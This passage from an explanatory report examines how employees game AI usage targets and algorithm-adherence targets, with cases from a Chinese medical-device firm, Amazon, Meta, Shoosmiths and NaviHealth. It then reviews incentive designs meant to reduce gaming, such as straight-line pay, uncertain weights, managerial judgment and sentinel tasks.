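Holstein and colleagues could also check their records for the ten images that the AI got wrong and people usually got right. Steyvers and colleagues found that people and image-recognition systems tend to make different mistakes, so few people deciding independently should choose the same wrong category as the AI out of 15 wrong ones. If people matched the AI's wrong answers much more often under the static bonus than without it, they were likely copying the AI or influenced by its advice.

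A new experiment could measure that influence directly by showing half the participants the advice "bear" and half the advice "dog" for the same photograph, with the same stated confidence and bonus. If 60 per cent of those who chose "solve" after seeing "bear" answered "bear", compared with 20 per cent of those who chose "solve" after seeing "dog", the advice would account for the 40-point difference. To separate deliberate copying from sincere persuasion, the researchers could ask some participants for an answer before showing any advice and then let them change it. Someone who first answers "dog", sees "bear", presses "solve" and enters "bear" has not reached that answer alone. If such switches became more common when the bonus was available, with the advice and the pay for a right answer unchanged, the bonus would probably be the cause.

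## What happens when employees are rewarded or penalised for how much they use AI?

The image experiment paid people to turn down AI advice. Many companies have the opposite worry because their staff hardly use the AI tools the company has bought or built. Some have set a *usage target*, a required or rewarded amount of AI use, such as a number of queries a month. A company can count queries exactly, but it can't easily tell whether a particular query helped with the work.

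The best evidence on how people respond comes from *When Less Is More*, in which Jie Gong, Jiayi Hou and three colleagues at the University of Hong Kong studied the Chinese medical-device company with the 200-query target. They had the text and time of every query that about 5,000 employees sent to the company's AI assistant from March to December 2025. They could therefore examine what people typed to reach the target, whereas earlier researchers mostly had to infer gaming from results such as sales totals or test answers.

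### A target of 200 queries

The company built the assistant on DeepSeek's language models and trained it further on technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing to visit a hospital could use it to write a customer profile and a sales pitch in about 10 minutes, instead of 40 to 60 minutes by hand. All non-production staff could use it from 1 March 2025, but by the end of that month only 14.8 per cent had sent it at least one query.

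On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered these staff to send at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who fell short would get a formal warning the first time, and anyone who did so repeatedly would be fined 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay.

The share of employees who had tried the assistant jumped to 46 per cent by the end of April and reached 59.1 per cent by the end of June. About two in five had still never used it after three months under threat of a fine. Lax enforcement may be part of the reason, as the study does not report how many people the company warned or fined. The size of the target may also have discouraged people, since someone willing to send 50 queries but not 200 had no reason to send any. When branches later cut the target to 100, first-time use rose for a short while, which fits that explanation.

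Many employees who used the assistant aimed for exactly the target. Of those who sent any queries in a given month, 12 per cent sent exactly 200 and only 5 per cent sent more than 220. Unlike salespeople, whose totals depend on customers, these employees could watch a running total on the screen and stop when they reached the target.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), an earlier account of the same company, reports that the warning applied only to people who sent fewer than 180 queries. This makes the pile-up look odder, because anyone who knew the cutoff could have stopped at 180 without risking a warning. Staff may not have known about it, or they may have treated 200 as a goal in itself, as the shop teams did with their commission steps.

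They also put off many of their queries until the end of the month. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3 per cent of the month's queries, compared with 7 to 8 per cent for each of the last few days. For someone sending 200 queries, that would mean about six a day early in the month and about 15 a day at the end. People who used the assistant only when their work called for it would have little reason to follow this pattern.

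The researchers had an AI model sort the queries into clearly work-related, weakly work-related, and personal or off-task. Three people also labelled a random sample of 1,000 queries, and their labels mostly matched the model's. Under the 200-query target, 31 per cent of queries were either off-task or exact repeats of a query the same person had already made that month. Off-task queries included requests for a groom's wedding speech and a logic puzzle for a fourth-grader, and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish.

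The 31 per cent may include some queries that were not gaming. An employee who is getting married might have asked for help with the speech whatever the target was, and one who repeats a question may want a better answer. The figure also misses some gaming. Changing one word in a query stopped it from counting as a repeat. A single technical term from the employee's field counted as clearly work-related, so a stent salesperson could type "stent", ignore the answer and still add to the total of work-related queries.

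### Cutting the target to 100

Branches told headquarters that staff found 200 queries time-consuming and hard to reach, and in July 2025 headquarters halved the target without having looked at what people were asking. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as an order and others as a suggestion. Nineteen branches switched in July and eight more by December, while 15 kept the old target for the rest of the year.

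This confusion let the researchers compare branches that switched to the lower target with branches that didn't. If queries per person fall by 40 in the branches that switch and by 10 over the same months in the others, the fall of 10 reflects changes across the whole company, such as fading novelty, and the lower target accounts for the other 30. This works only if queries would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups. The trends were roughly similar before the change, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would switch. But the branches weren't chosen at random, so something else that changed in a branch at the same time, such as its manager, could still affect the result.

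| Outcome, per employee per month | Estimated effect of the lower target | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 28.69 fewer | 17 to 43 fewer |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 25.97 fewer | 19 to 33 fewer |
| Non-repeated, work-related queries | 2.72 fewer | 14 fewer to 7 more |
| Sales (sales staff only) | 7% higher | 1% to 15% higher |

About 90 per cent of the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task. The target was cut by 100 queries, but the total fell by much less because many people had been sending few queries or none.

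The estimated loss of work-related queries is close to zero, but the data are compatible with a loss of up to 14 a month. When the researchers allowed each branch its own trend, the estimated loss rose to about 9 a month. The monthly number of the most specific queries, about a particular product and a particular customer or problem, rose by 11.5 from a starting average of roughly 12 to 15. If the AI model scored the queries correctly, people were asking fewer questions overall but putting more thought into some of them.

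Employees who had made between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old target cut their use by about 59 queries a month, of which 39 were repeated or off-task and 20 were work-related. Those 20 may have been useful questions that the higher target had prompted, or filler that sounded like work. Everyone else's total use hardly changed, but they made about 13 fewer repeated or off-task queries and 14 more work-related ones.

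People who had tried the assistant in March, before they had to use it, also cut back by about 53 queries a month, compared with 23 for the rest. They had evidently padded their totals despite being interested in the tool.

Staff still aimed for the new target, and 11 per cent of active users sent exactly 100 queries. But a quarter of active users now exceeded the target by more than 10 per cent, up from one in 20, and the share of repeated or off-task queries fell from 31 to 18 per cent. The end-of-month rush also eased.

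### Did less AI use really raise sales?

The 7 per cent rise in sales is the study's most striking result and the one that most needs confirmation. The researchers had individual sales figures for more than 500 people in eight branches. The estimate changed little when they left out any one branch, so a single large contract is unlikely to explain it. They suggest that salespeople spent less time filling the quota, asked better questions, or did less last-minute catching up when they should have been selling.

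Saved time alone could hardly explain a seven per cent gain. Sales staff sent about 30 fewer queries a month after the cut. Seven per cent of a 160-hour month is about 11 hours, so each of those queries would need to have taken more than 20 minutes, but typing "stent" takes a few seconds. The lost time might have been unusually valuable if staff were rushing to send queries on the same days they were rushing to close deals, but the study can't show whether they were.

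The study's own figures on queries and sales also suggest a smaller effect. In months when a salesperson sent one more repeated or off-task query, their sales were about 0.025 per cent lower, while one more work-related query was associated with sales about 0.018 per cent higher. Applying those rates to the change in sales staff's queries predicts a rise in sales of about 0.7 per cent, a tenth of the estimate. The rates are only correlations, and the calculation leaves out any effect on morale or on when people did their work. Still, a true effect nearer the bottom of the 1 to 15 per cent range would be easier to explain.

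Gong and colleagues first reported that salespeople who sent more queries in total sold less. In their later, fuller analysis, that relationship is weak enough to be due to chance, and only repeated or off-task queries are clearly associated with lower sales. They also could not see whether anyone used the assistant's answers, or how the lower target affected the work of engineers, technical support or administrators.

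### Was the target worth having at all?

The main evidence for a usage target comes from April. The assistant was free to employees and apparently saved time on common jobs, but only about one employee in seven had tried it before the order. A month after the order, nearly half had.

A target can overcome some of the reasons people avoid a useful tool. Suppose it takes a salesperson three hours to learn to use the AI assistant well, and it then saves half an hour on each hospital visit. The salesperson would recover the three hours after six visits, but may keep putting off learning it if their diary is full, particularly if nobody has promised that it will work. Employees may also fear that showing what AI can do will cost them their jobs, so that they bear the risk while the company benefits. Requiring everyone to try the tool can overcome the delay, but not the fear of job losses.

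Besides the filler, employees in the average branch each sent roughly 50 to 60 non-repeated, work-related queries per month between March and June. Even if half of those were padding, the rest would still be well above the near-zero use that Gong and colleagues describe for the period before the order.

It is less certain how much of this the target caused. All the branches received the order at the same time, so there was no comparison group without a target, and employees had only one month to try the assistant voluntarily. Some who first used it in May might have done so anyway after hearing about it from a colleague. So the study can estimate the effect of lowering a target but not of introducing one. It also can't show whether 100 was better than 50, or whether the company could have dropped the target once people had learned to use the assistant.

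A large trial at an engineering company could fill part of this gap. *Incentive Structures for AI Technology Adoption* (Berndt and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan, registered by researchers from Siemens, Harvard Business School and LMU Munich, to randomly assign about 1,500 engineering teams to three groups. One group would get no incentives to use a new AI engineering assistant, one would get individual incentives, and one would get incentives for managers and teams. The incentives were to run from February to April 2026.

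Random assignment would show whether incentives cause people to take up a tool, but the plan's three main outcomes all measure use: how often engineers use the assistant, how many of its three main features they use, and whether they still use it weekly in weeks 9 to 12. Engineers could raise all three without benefiting. The incentives are also still running in weeks 9 to 12, so use in those weeks can't show that a habit has formed. The researchers planned to collect data for three more months after the incentives end, and to record how often engineers compile their code, how many errors they make and how productive they feel. Those results will be better evidence of whether the incentives were worth paying.

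### Rankings at Meta and Amazon

Technology companies have tended to count tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes, instead of queries. Token counts are much easier to game. An employee at the medical-device company had to type every pointless question, which was slow and dull, but an engineer can leave an AI agent working unattended on a pointless task with almost no effort, at the employer's expense.

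Fortune (2026) reported that "Claudeonomics", an internal ranking of AI use built by a Meta employee, covered roughly 85,000 workers. Neither Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, nor its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, made the top 250. The workers used more than 60 trillion tokens in one 30-day period, an average of about 700 million each. Nobody can read that much in a month, so most of it must have been text passed between the models and other software. A high total is therefore weak evidence that a person was paying attention to what the AI produced.

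Amazon's ranking, KiroRank, became better known because the company shut it down in May 2026. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) describes it as a leaderboard that employees created to track token use, and repeats a Business Insider report that some of them ran AI agents on pointless tasks to climb it. A senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", and a spokesperson said the ranking was never meant to encourage that.

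Accounts differ on how far management was responsible. Human Resources Director's *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) attributes the ranking to Amazon itself. The company did have its own target of getting more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI tools every week. But a developer could satisfy this with one short question a week, so the target gave nobody a reason to use tokens heavily.

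Employees reportedly gamed KiroRank even though it paid no bonus. Fortune reported that Amazon had told staff their token use would not count in performance reviews, but that several had told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching it anyway. One described "so much pressure" to use the tools. An engineer who believes this and hopes for promotion or fears a layoff has reason to look busy with AI.

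These reports, which rest on what employees told journalists, establish that some people at Amazon gamed the ranking. They do not give the number of people involved or the share of tokens wasted, so nobody can compare the scale of the problem with the 31 per cent at the medical-device company. Large AI bills do not prove gaming. Tech Times UK also reports that Uber had used up its annual budget for Anthropic's coding tool by April 2026, apparently because engineers adopted it faster than the company expected, and they may have been doing useful work with it.

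On 27 October 2026 Amazon published guidance for its software engineers. In *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes the guidance's author, the engineer and vice president Terk Terkowitz, as calling counts of tokens and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity. Terkowitz warned that turning them into targets could raise costs and make software needlessly complicated. Under the guidance, an engineer who finds that AI doesn't help with a task should explain why to a manager, which is described as "a finding, not a failing".

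Amazon still counts AI usage, however. Terkowitz wrote that usage figures still "correlate well" with the results the company wants, and that staff could reasonably consider them, with care, when thinking about their careers. He suggested that managers ask the lightest users on their teams why they use AI so little, and check whether the heaviest users are producing more.

Checking what heavy users produce is sensible, because it compares the measure with something closer to the goal. But the reference to careers weakens the message, since an engineer who reads that token counts are a bad target but may still affect their career has good reason to keep their count up. If enough engineers do so, the correlation that justified using the figures may weaken. The Miami Herald reports that Amazon has also moved to a measure called "normalised deployments", which counts AI-assisted code that the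 company puts into use. An agent doing pointless work would no longer raise the figure, though splitting one useful change into several small ones might, depending on how Amazon counts them.

Usage figures also leave out work that AI users create for other people. Osmonbekov reports that Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, complained in September 2026 of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues have to sort out. Lütke had earlier told staff that using AI was a basic expectation. Slop grenades raise the sender's AI use, and may also raise the receiver's if the receiver asks an AI to summarise the email.

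### A million prompts at a law firm

In April 2025 the British law firm Shoosmiths announced that it would add £1 million to its staff bonus pool if staff together sent one million prompts to Microsoft Copilot, a general AI assistant, during the financial year (Shoosmiths, 2025). The firm calculated that four prompts per person per working day would comfortably exceed the target, and it promised to publish progress every month.

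Staff reached the one-million target four months early. Law Gazette reported that the payment still depended on the firm meeting certain financial targets. It also reported that staff used Copilot for jobs such as checking emails, summarising and research, not for work that needed legal expertise.

A shared target gives each person little financial reason to game it. About 1,100 people sending four prompts a day would reach a million in roughly 225 working days. If the firm had that many staff, the average share of the pot would be about £900, and one employee's extra 100 prompts would almost never determine whether it was paid out. An employee at the medical-device company, by contrast, could avoid a warning by typing a few more queries. Sharing the target also gives each lawyer little financial reason to use Copilot well, so the monthly updates and encouragement from colleagues may have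 mattered more than the money.

In City AM's *City law firm Shoosmiths invests extra £1m in firm's bonus pot*, the firm's chief executive, David Jackson, said that financial incentives of this kind "absolutely" work. They worked in the sense that people sent prompts. The firm also learned from the prompt count that personal assistants were using Copilot less than other staff. Jackson attributed this partly to fear for their jobs, and the firm arranged sessions to reassure them. Using the data this way doesn't require rewarding anyone for sending prompts.

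Partners also used Copilot much less than junior lawyers. Jackson thought this was right, because a partner's job was to check the work with human judgment. Some partners might therefore have supervised less well if they had sent more prompts. Shoosmiths has since set aside a second £1 million to encourage staff to earn one of four levels of certificate in using AI.

### Usage data and layoffs

Workers may fear losing their jobs more than they want a bonus. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company over its decision to lay off about 8,000 people. They claim that Meta chose whom to dismiss partly from dashboards of AI token use, records of keystrokes and other activity, and algorithm-assisted rankings (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). All 26 had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave, and they say this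 counted against them in the scores. Meta replied that the claims had no merit and that people, not AI, made its decisions about staff.

The court will have to establish whether Meta used token counts in this way. Even if people made the decisions, they could have either looked at the dashboards or ignored them. In any case, someone who uses AI as much as their teammates while at work, but is on leave for three months out of six, will have half their teammates' token total. Dividing by days worked would correct that error, but it would not make token use a good guide to who is worth keeping.

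The allegation may affect behaviour even if it is false. An employee who thinks they could lose their job over a low count has a much stronger reason to game the count than one who faces a 200-yuan fine, and an employer that never uses the figures may struggle to prove that to its staff.

### A target for agreeing with a forecast

Other targets reward employees for agreeing with an algorithm, regardless of how often they use it. The best-known reported case involves NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth that managed rehabilitation for older patients in private Medicare plans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, forecast how many days of care each new patient would need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database.

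According to the Online Journalism Awards' summary of an investigation by the news site STAT, NaviHealth set an overall target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1 per cent of the number of days an algorithm had forecast, and staff who strayed from the forecasts could lose their jobs. Patients' families make the same allegation in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, and their *Amended Complaint* (2024) says the company set the target to limit employees' freedom to depart from the algorithm.

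A one per cent margin is very strict if it applies to each patient, because a stay forecast at 20 days could vary by less than five hours either way. The margin leaves more room if it applies to the average. A group of 100 patients, each forecast to stay 20 days, could go over by 20 days in total, and one patient could stay an extra week if others left a little early. But the patient who needs more time then depends on someone else needing less, and a case manager has no medical reason to link the two.

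UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm determines what it will pay for. NaviHealth told the STAT reporters Ross and Herman that the tool was a guide to help staff tell families and care providers what a patient might need. A UnitedHealth spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of each patient's plan, and that the lawsuit had no merit. The company's description and the reported target could both be accurate, because employees with the authority to overrule the algorithm may still follow it if they are afraid to disagree with it.

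The families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, and the case was still open in September 2026. That month, Potter (2026) wrote in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the lawsuit had survived a major challenge and that UnitedHealth had been forced to turn over internal information. Potter is a critic of the industry, but both developments are procedural, and neither establishes that the allegations are true.

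If the target worked as the families allege, staff who met it were doing what the company had asked, not necessarily gaming it. The harm would come from distortion, because a stay can match the forecast without being right for the patient. An employee who thought a patient needed 25 days when the forecast was 18 would risk discipline for acting on that judgment. The static bonus in the image experiment paid people to record disagreement with the AI, whereas this target would have punished disagreement. Neither incentive depended on whether the AI was right about the particular image or patient.

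Such a target can also hide the algorithm's mistakes. If the insurer stops paying on day 18 and the patient goes home, the records show an 18-day stay and the forecast looks perfect. The more closely staff follow the algorithm, the more accurate it appears, and a later version trained on the same records will repeat the error.

Appeals offer a partial outside check. The lawsuit alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, and that about 90 per cent of the refusals they challenged were overturned. Many people have quoted the 90 per cent figure as the algorithm's error rate, although it covers only the refusals that patients challenged. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People probably appeal when their case is strong, so mistakes may be much less common among the other 9,980 refusals, but even one in ten would be nearly 1,000 people.

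## Which changes to a reward scheme reduce gaming, and what do they cost?

An employer can make gaming less profitable in several ways, but most of them also weaken the reason to work hard or give people something new to exploit. The right choice depends partly on the kind of gaming, since discouraging a salesperson from moving orders between quarters requires a different change from discouraging a clerk from approving whatever the AI suggests.

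### Weaker rewards

The simplest change is to pay less for the measured result, or to pay a plain salary. People then gain less by gaming the measure and have less reason to neglect uncounted work, but they also gain less by doing the counted work honestly. At the online shop, halving the bonus per ticket would halve both the ticket-splitting and the number of questions answered.

Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) provide some evidence on what people do when a reward stops, from 458 sales territories of a drug company in an emerging market. Its salespeople visited pharmacies, where a good visit led to an immediate order. They also visited doctors, who might then prescribe the company's drugs more often, though nobody could trace a sale to a particular doctor. Salespeople were paid a lump sum for reaching a quarterly quota and nothing for selling more. Those who reached it then reported about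 60 per cent more doctor visits than before, and about half as many pharmacy visits. They seem to have turned to useful, unrewarded work once extra sales earned them nothing. But the company also penalised anyone who reported too few doctor visits in a quarter, so some may have been catching up on visits they had to make anyway.

A lower target can reduce gaming in the same way as a smaller reward. When the medical-device company halved its target for AI queries, most of the queries that disappeared were filler. Neither change removes other motives for gaming, such as hopes of promotion. An employer that pays its best people the same as everyone else may also lose them to a competitor.

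### Straight-line pay

In *Paying People to Lie*, Jensen (2003) argued that companies should remove targets from their pay formulas and pay the same amount for every unit of the measure. He pointed out that managers game a target twice, first by understating what they can achieve when they negotiate it, and again when they try to reach it. At one drinks company, a regional sales chief forecast low holiday demand so the figure would be easy to beat. The operations staff believed the forecast, and the region ran out of the company's main product. If every sale had earned the same amount regardless of the forecast, the sales chief would have gained nothing by lowering it.

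Removing the threshold doesn't prevent gaming if pay still rises faster at some levels of performance than at others. In Jensen's example, a manager earns $10,000 for reaching 80 per cent of the budget, $12,000 for meeting it exactly and $20,000 for reaching 120 per cent. A manager who alternates between 80 and 120 per cent averages $15,000 a year, $3,000 more than one who meets the budget every year, even though the swings don't benefit the company.

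Chrysler tried a plan of this kind in 2001. It paid dealers $150 a car once they passed 75 per cent of a monthly target, $250 at the full target and $500 above 110 per cent. In April, dealers who expected to miss the target cut their orders, and Chrysler's sales fell by 18 per cent in a market that was down about 10 per cent. Jensen suspected that dealers were saving sales for May. Chrysler's chief executive blamed confusion about the plan, and one dealer said that people missing the target became cautious about stock.

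The drug company partly tested straight-line pay when it replaced its lump sum with a commission on every sale above a lower quota. Kishore and colleagues estimated that sales per person rose by about 24 per cent, with the largest gains in the weakest territories, and they found fewer signs that salespeople were moving orders between quarters. The estimate depends heavily on adjustments for season, territory and quota, as the unadjusted average rose by only about 10 per cent. The study also had no comparison group still on the old plan. Rigoglioso (2011) reports that sales at another large company rose by $1 million a month after it removed quotas.

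The new plan also had drawbacks. Incentive payments per salesperson more than doubled, though they were still little more than 1 per cent of sales. Salespeople also made about a fifth fewer visits to doctors and more than a third more visits to pharmacies. Under the old plan, they had time to visit doctors once they had met the quota, but a commission always gives them a reason to make another sale.

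Straight-line pay also leaves people a reason to lie. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon compared it with a target in a word game much like the one Schweitzer and colleagues used. Their 158 students earned either 40 cents for each word, $3.60 for each round with at least nine words, or $3.60 for each round in which they did better than most of the others. A student with eight words could gain $3.60 by falsely claiming one more under the target, but only 40 cents under the rate per word. For a student with three words, the same lie would earn nothing under the target and 40 cents under the rate per word. Cadsby and colleagues showed that theory alone can't predict which scheme produces more lying, because that depends on how quickly guilt grows with the size of the lie.

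In the experiment, students with the target claimed more than two and a half times as many false words as students in either of the other groups, while all three groups produced about the same number of real words. This supports Jensen's argument, but the experiment ran only one session of each scheme, and some of the false claims earned nothing and were probably mistakes.

Jensen accepted that companies would still need audits to catch people who overstate their results. Few managers have to hand back salary after a bad year, so real pay stops falling below some level of performance and is not fully linear. Jensen also noted that people lie to meet targets even when no money is attached, so a company that stops paying for a target but keeps praising people who hit it may still encourage lying. His prediction that productivity could rise by 50 to 100 per cent is much less secure. It relies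 on a 1952 study of a single machine shop, and he knew of no good estimate for companies in general.

### Several measures

If a measure leaves out half the job, the employer can try to measure the other half too. The online shop would gain more from a perfect count of help-page work than from ending ticket-splitting. But a real count would have faults. Suppose the shop pays for each edit to a help page, and the worker can make three trivial edits with the effort that one useful edit takes. The bonus on tickets stays at 0.5, and the cost of effort is unchanged.

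| Bonus per edit | Useful edits | Trivial edits | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | −0.50 |

A shop that understood the new measure perfectly could never lose by adding it, because it could always give the measure a very small weight. But a shop that has to guess the weight can end up worse off. In this example, paying the same for an edit as for a ticket is much worse than not counting edits at all, even though equal pay looks reasonable.

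Leaving the weights unstated, by contrast, gives managers no guidance when goals conflict. Jensen gives the example of a company that wants both higher profit and a larger market share. If a manager can win more customers only by cutting prices so far that profit falls, the manager has to choose between the two goals and can afterwards take credit for whichever figure went up.

Combining two figures into a ratio doesn't solve this. A manager paid on return on assets (profit divided by the value of what the business owns) will prefer a $1,000 machine that returns 40 per cent a year to a $10,000 machine that returns 20 per cent. After paying 10 per cent a year for the money, the company earns $300 a year from the small machine and $1,000 from the large one. It should buy both, but adding the large one would lower the manager's ratio. Jensen thought ratios were always wrong as performance measures,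 though he admitted they can work if someone else fixes the size of the investment.

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, suggests imagining how people could game a measure before introducing it. This costs very little, but the staff who know the best ways to game it may have the least reason to reveal them.

### Uncertain weights

Students who don't know which topics an exam will cover have to revise all of them. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham made this argument about civil service exams in 1830, and Bevan and Hood applied it to English hospitals in 2004. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when the argument holds for pay.

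Suppose a worker divides eight hours between two tasks and finds one slightly easier. If the employer pays $10 an hour for both, the worker spends all eight hours on the easier task and earns $80. Now suppose the employer announces that a coin toss at the end of the day will decide which task pays $20 an hour and which pays nothing. Eight hours on the easier task would bring either $160 or nothing, while an even split would bring $80 for certain. A worker who dislikes risk will move towards the even split, perhaps spending five hours on the easier task and three on the other, which brings either $100 or $60.

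Ederer and colleagues modeled an employer who can't tell which workers find the first task easier and which the second. They proved that no published straight-line pay formula, or choice of such formulas, could get both kinds of worker to do some of each task. Tossing a coin between two formulas can achieve this. But the employer then has to pay more on average, because a worker who dislikes risk would rather have a certain $80 than an even chance of $100 or $60.

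A published formula is still better if the employer knows which task each worker prefers, because it can then adjust the rates directly. It is also better if workers hardly mind risk, because the coin toss won't change what they do, or if the employer cares mainly about the total amount of work, because it then gains too little from a better balance to justify the extra pay. An uncertain formula works best when workers only slightly prefer one task, or when they strongly dislike risk and luck has little effect on the measures.

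The evidence outside the model is limited. Ederer and colleagues describe law schools that responded to a published ranking formula by cutting full-time places to raise their median entrance scores, and by creating jobs for their own graduates. The example shows that schools gamed a published formula, but it does not show that hiding the formula would have stopped them.

Many workers would also find the coin toss unfair. If one person works five hours on the first task and three on the second, and a colleague does the reverse, one gets $100 and the other $60 for equally useful work. Manheim warns that secrecy can damage trust, and that the law may require employers to be open about their measures. The coin toss is less secretive than hidden weights, because workers know both formulas and the odds. An employer that chose the weights after seeing the results could pick whichever formula cost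 it less.

### A manager's judgment

A supervisor who reads some of the online shop's tickets can see that a worker is splitting them, which the ticket count alone doesn't show. Jensen, following George Baker, thought every company needed some judgment of this kind. He argued that if a company could measure a job perfectly, it could buy the work from an outside contractor instead.

A court can check a sales total but not whether a manager honestly thought someone's work was poor, so an employee whose bonus depends on a manager's judgment has to trust the company's promise to pay it. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) examines how such promises interact with pay based on objective measures.

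Suppose a company promises a worker $1,000 a year for work that the manager judges to be good. The company could save $1,000 by falsely calling the work poor, but the worker would never trust it again, and it would have to base pay on a numerical measure instead. If that would lower its profit by $200 a year, the loss is worth about $2,000 at an interest rate of 10 per cent, so the company keeps its promise. If a better numerical measure reduces the yearly loss to $50, the total loss is only about $500, and the company would gain by breaking its promise. The worker can see this, and so stops believing the promise.

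A good enough formula can therefore make judgment-based bonuses unworkable, even ones that would have given better results than the formula. But Baker and colleagues also found cases where formulas and judgment-based bonuses support each other. If the company couldn't profitably employ the worker using a formula alone, a better measure makes the relationship more valuable and gives the company more reason to pay the bonuses it promised.

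The best-known drawback of relying on managers' judgment is favouritism. A manager may reward friends or people who never complain, and staff then have a reason to please the manager instead of the customers. Adding official measures doesn't necessarily prevent this because, as Manheim points out, managers can apply them selectively to justify promotions they decided on for other reasons. The sales managers in Benson's study used their discretion over quotas partly to help meet their own quotas.

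Asking more people to assess an employee's performance may reduce gaming only for a while. *Learning to Game the System* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2020) describes how General Electric had employees review their colleagues. For the first few years the reviews helped distinguish good managers from weak ones, but employees gradually learned to manipulate them so that everyone got a good rating.

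### Sentinel tasks

Paying for correct outputs becomes very expensive when the AI is rarely wrong, so Yin and colleagues propose planting *sentinel tasks*, on which the employer knows that the AI's suggestion is wrong. Workers know how common these tasks are and earn a bonus for each one they get right.

Let ρ be the share of tasks that are sentinel tasks and b the bonus. In Yin and colleagues' main example, effort e again catches an error with probability e and costs e²/2. A little more effort raises the expected bonus at a rate of ρb and the effort cost at a rate of e, so a worker who doesn't mind risk chooses e = ρb, however often the AI errs on ordinary tasks. If one task in ten is a sentinel task and the bonus is $5, the worker catches half the errors and the average bonus is 25 cents per task. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the simple reward for correct outputs cost $49.75 per output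 to get the same effort.

The scheme works only if workers can't recognise a sentinel task without checking it. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI mistakes that people have since corrected, because they don't look artificial. An employer whose AI is very accurate may have few of these. Employers can also introduce errors into correct AI answers, which is easier to do in large numbers, but those errors may look odd.

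If workers can partly tell sentinel tasks from ordinary ones, their effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel task. Suppose they learn to spot some of the planted errors, and so lower their estimate of that chance from 10 per cent to 4. With a $5 bonus, their effort falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If they can recognise every sentinel task, it falls to zero.

Workers can also game the bonus itself, because the AI is always wrong on sentinel tasks and agreeing with it never earns a bonus. If insurance clerks can only pay or refuse a claim, a clerk who reversed every AI recommendation without reading the claims would collect every bonus while getting most ordinary claims wrong. The model excludes this behaviour by assuming that a worker either corrects an error or passes on the AI's answer. An employer could prevent it by also planting cases on which the AI is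 known to be right, and cutting the bonus of anyone who reverses the AI's answer on them.

Sentinel tasks also take time without producing new results. If they make up a tenth of the work, staff must complete about 1,111 tasks to finish 1,000 real ones. In a hospital, someone would have to make sure no planted error affected a patient's treatment.

Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data, using simulated workers. To produce equally precise estimates, it needed about 80 per cent less money than standard methods on the survey data and about 70 per cent less on the protein data. Part of the saving came from choosing which items to send to workers. The method still did better than standard methods when workers responded only a quarter to three quarters as strongly as the employer expected.

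### Rewards that vary by case

An employer can also pay more where human effort is most useful, such as on cases where the AI is unsure. The dynamic bonus in the image experiment did this, and the results were promising but uncertain.

A bonus on doubtful claims works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors. Suppose an AI system is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims and marks 200 as doubtful. If 80 of the errors are among those 200, the bonus directs clerks to a group in which two in five recommendations are wrong. If only 30 of the errors are there, the other 70 are among the 800 claims that carry no bonus, which clerks may now check less carefully.

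Clerks may be just as bad as the AI at deciding the doubtful claims, so even a good guide to the AI's errors doesn't show where people can correct them. To find out where they can, the insurer could have clerks decide a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's advice. Deciding claims this way would be slower, and the insurer would have to repeat the exercise whenever the AI changed.

Varying which tasks people see may work better than varying the bonus. In one version of Yin and colleagues' model, where effort is equally effective on every task, the best bonus is the same for all tasks, and the employer does better by sending people more of the tasks on which it expects the AI's errors to be large. For tasks that are harder to check, Yin and colleagues suggest larger bonuses or more frequent sentinel tasks, but they have not worked out the best combination.

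Paying more for certain cases also gives people a reason to mislabel others as that type. If clerks decide which claims count as complex, they will label some simple claims as complex. The insurer can avoid this by using a label that clerks can't change, such as the AI's recorded confidence.

### Changing the rule over time

A rule that never changes gives people time to discover its weaknesses. In Li and colleagues' model, a worker has two tasks, and the employer's measure is more sensitive to one than the other, but at first nobody knows which. A worker who neglects one task without getting caught learns that the employer is less likely to notice neglect of that task, and can neglect it again. If the employer switches to a measure with different weaknesses, that knowledge becomes useless.

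Suppose a shortcut is worth $100 a month, and the risk of getting caught while looking for one costs a worker $500 on average. If the measure stays the same for two years, a worker who finds a shortcut early can gain more than $2,000. If the employer has a one in four chance of replacing the measure each month, the shortcut lasts only three more months on average, and the $300 gain doesn't justify the search. Random replacement can therefore be worthwhile even before anyone has gamed the measure.

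It works less well if workers discover the weaknesses just by doing their jobs, because there is no search to discourage. Li and colleagues found that in this case it can be better to keep a measure for a set period and then replace it. They see a similar pattern in the American job-training system that Courty and Marschke studied. As agencies learned to game the measure, the Department of Labor kept changing the date on which it recorded whether trainees had jobs.

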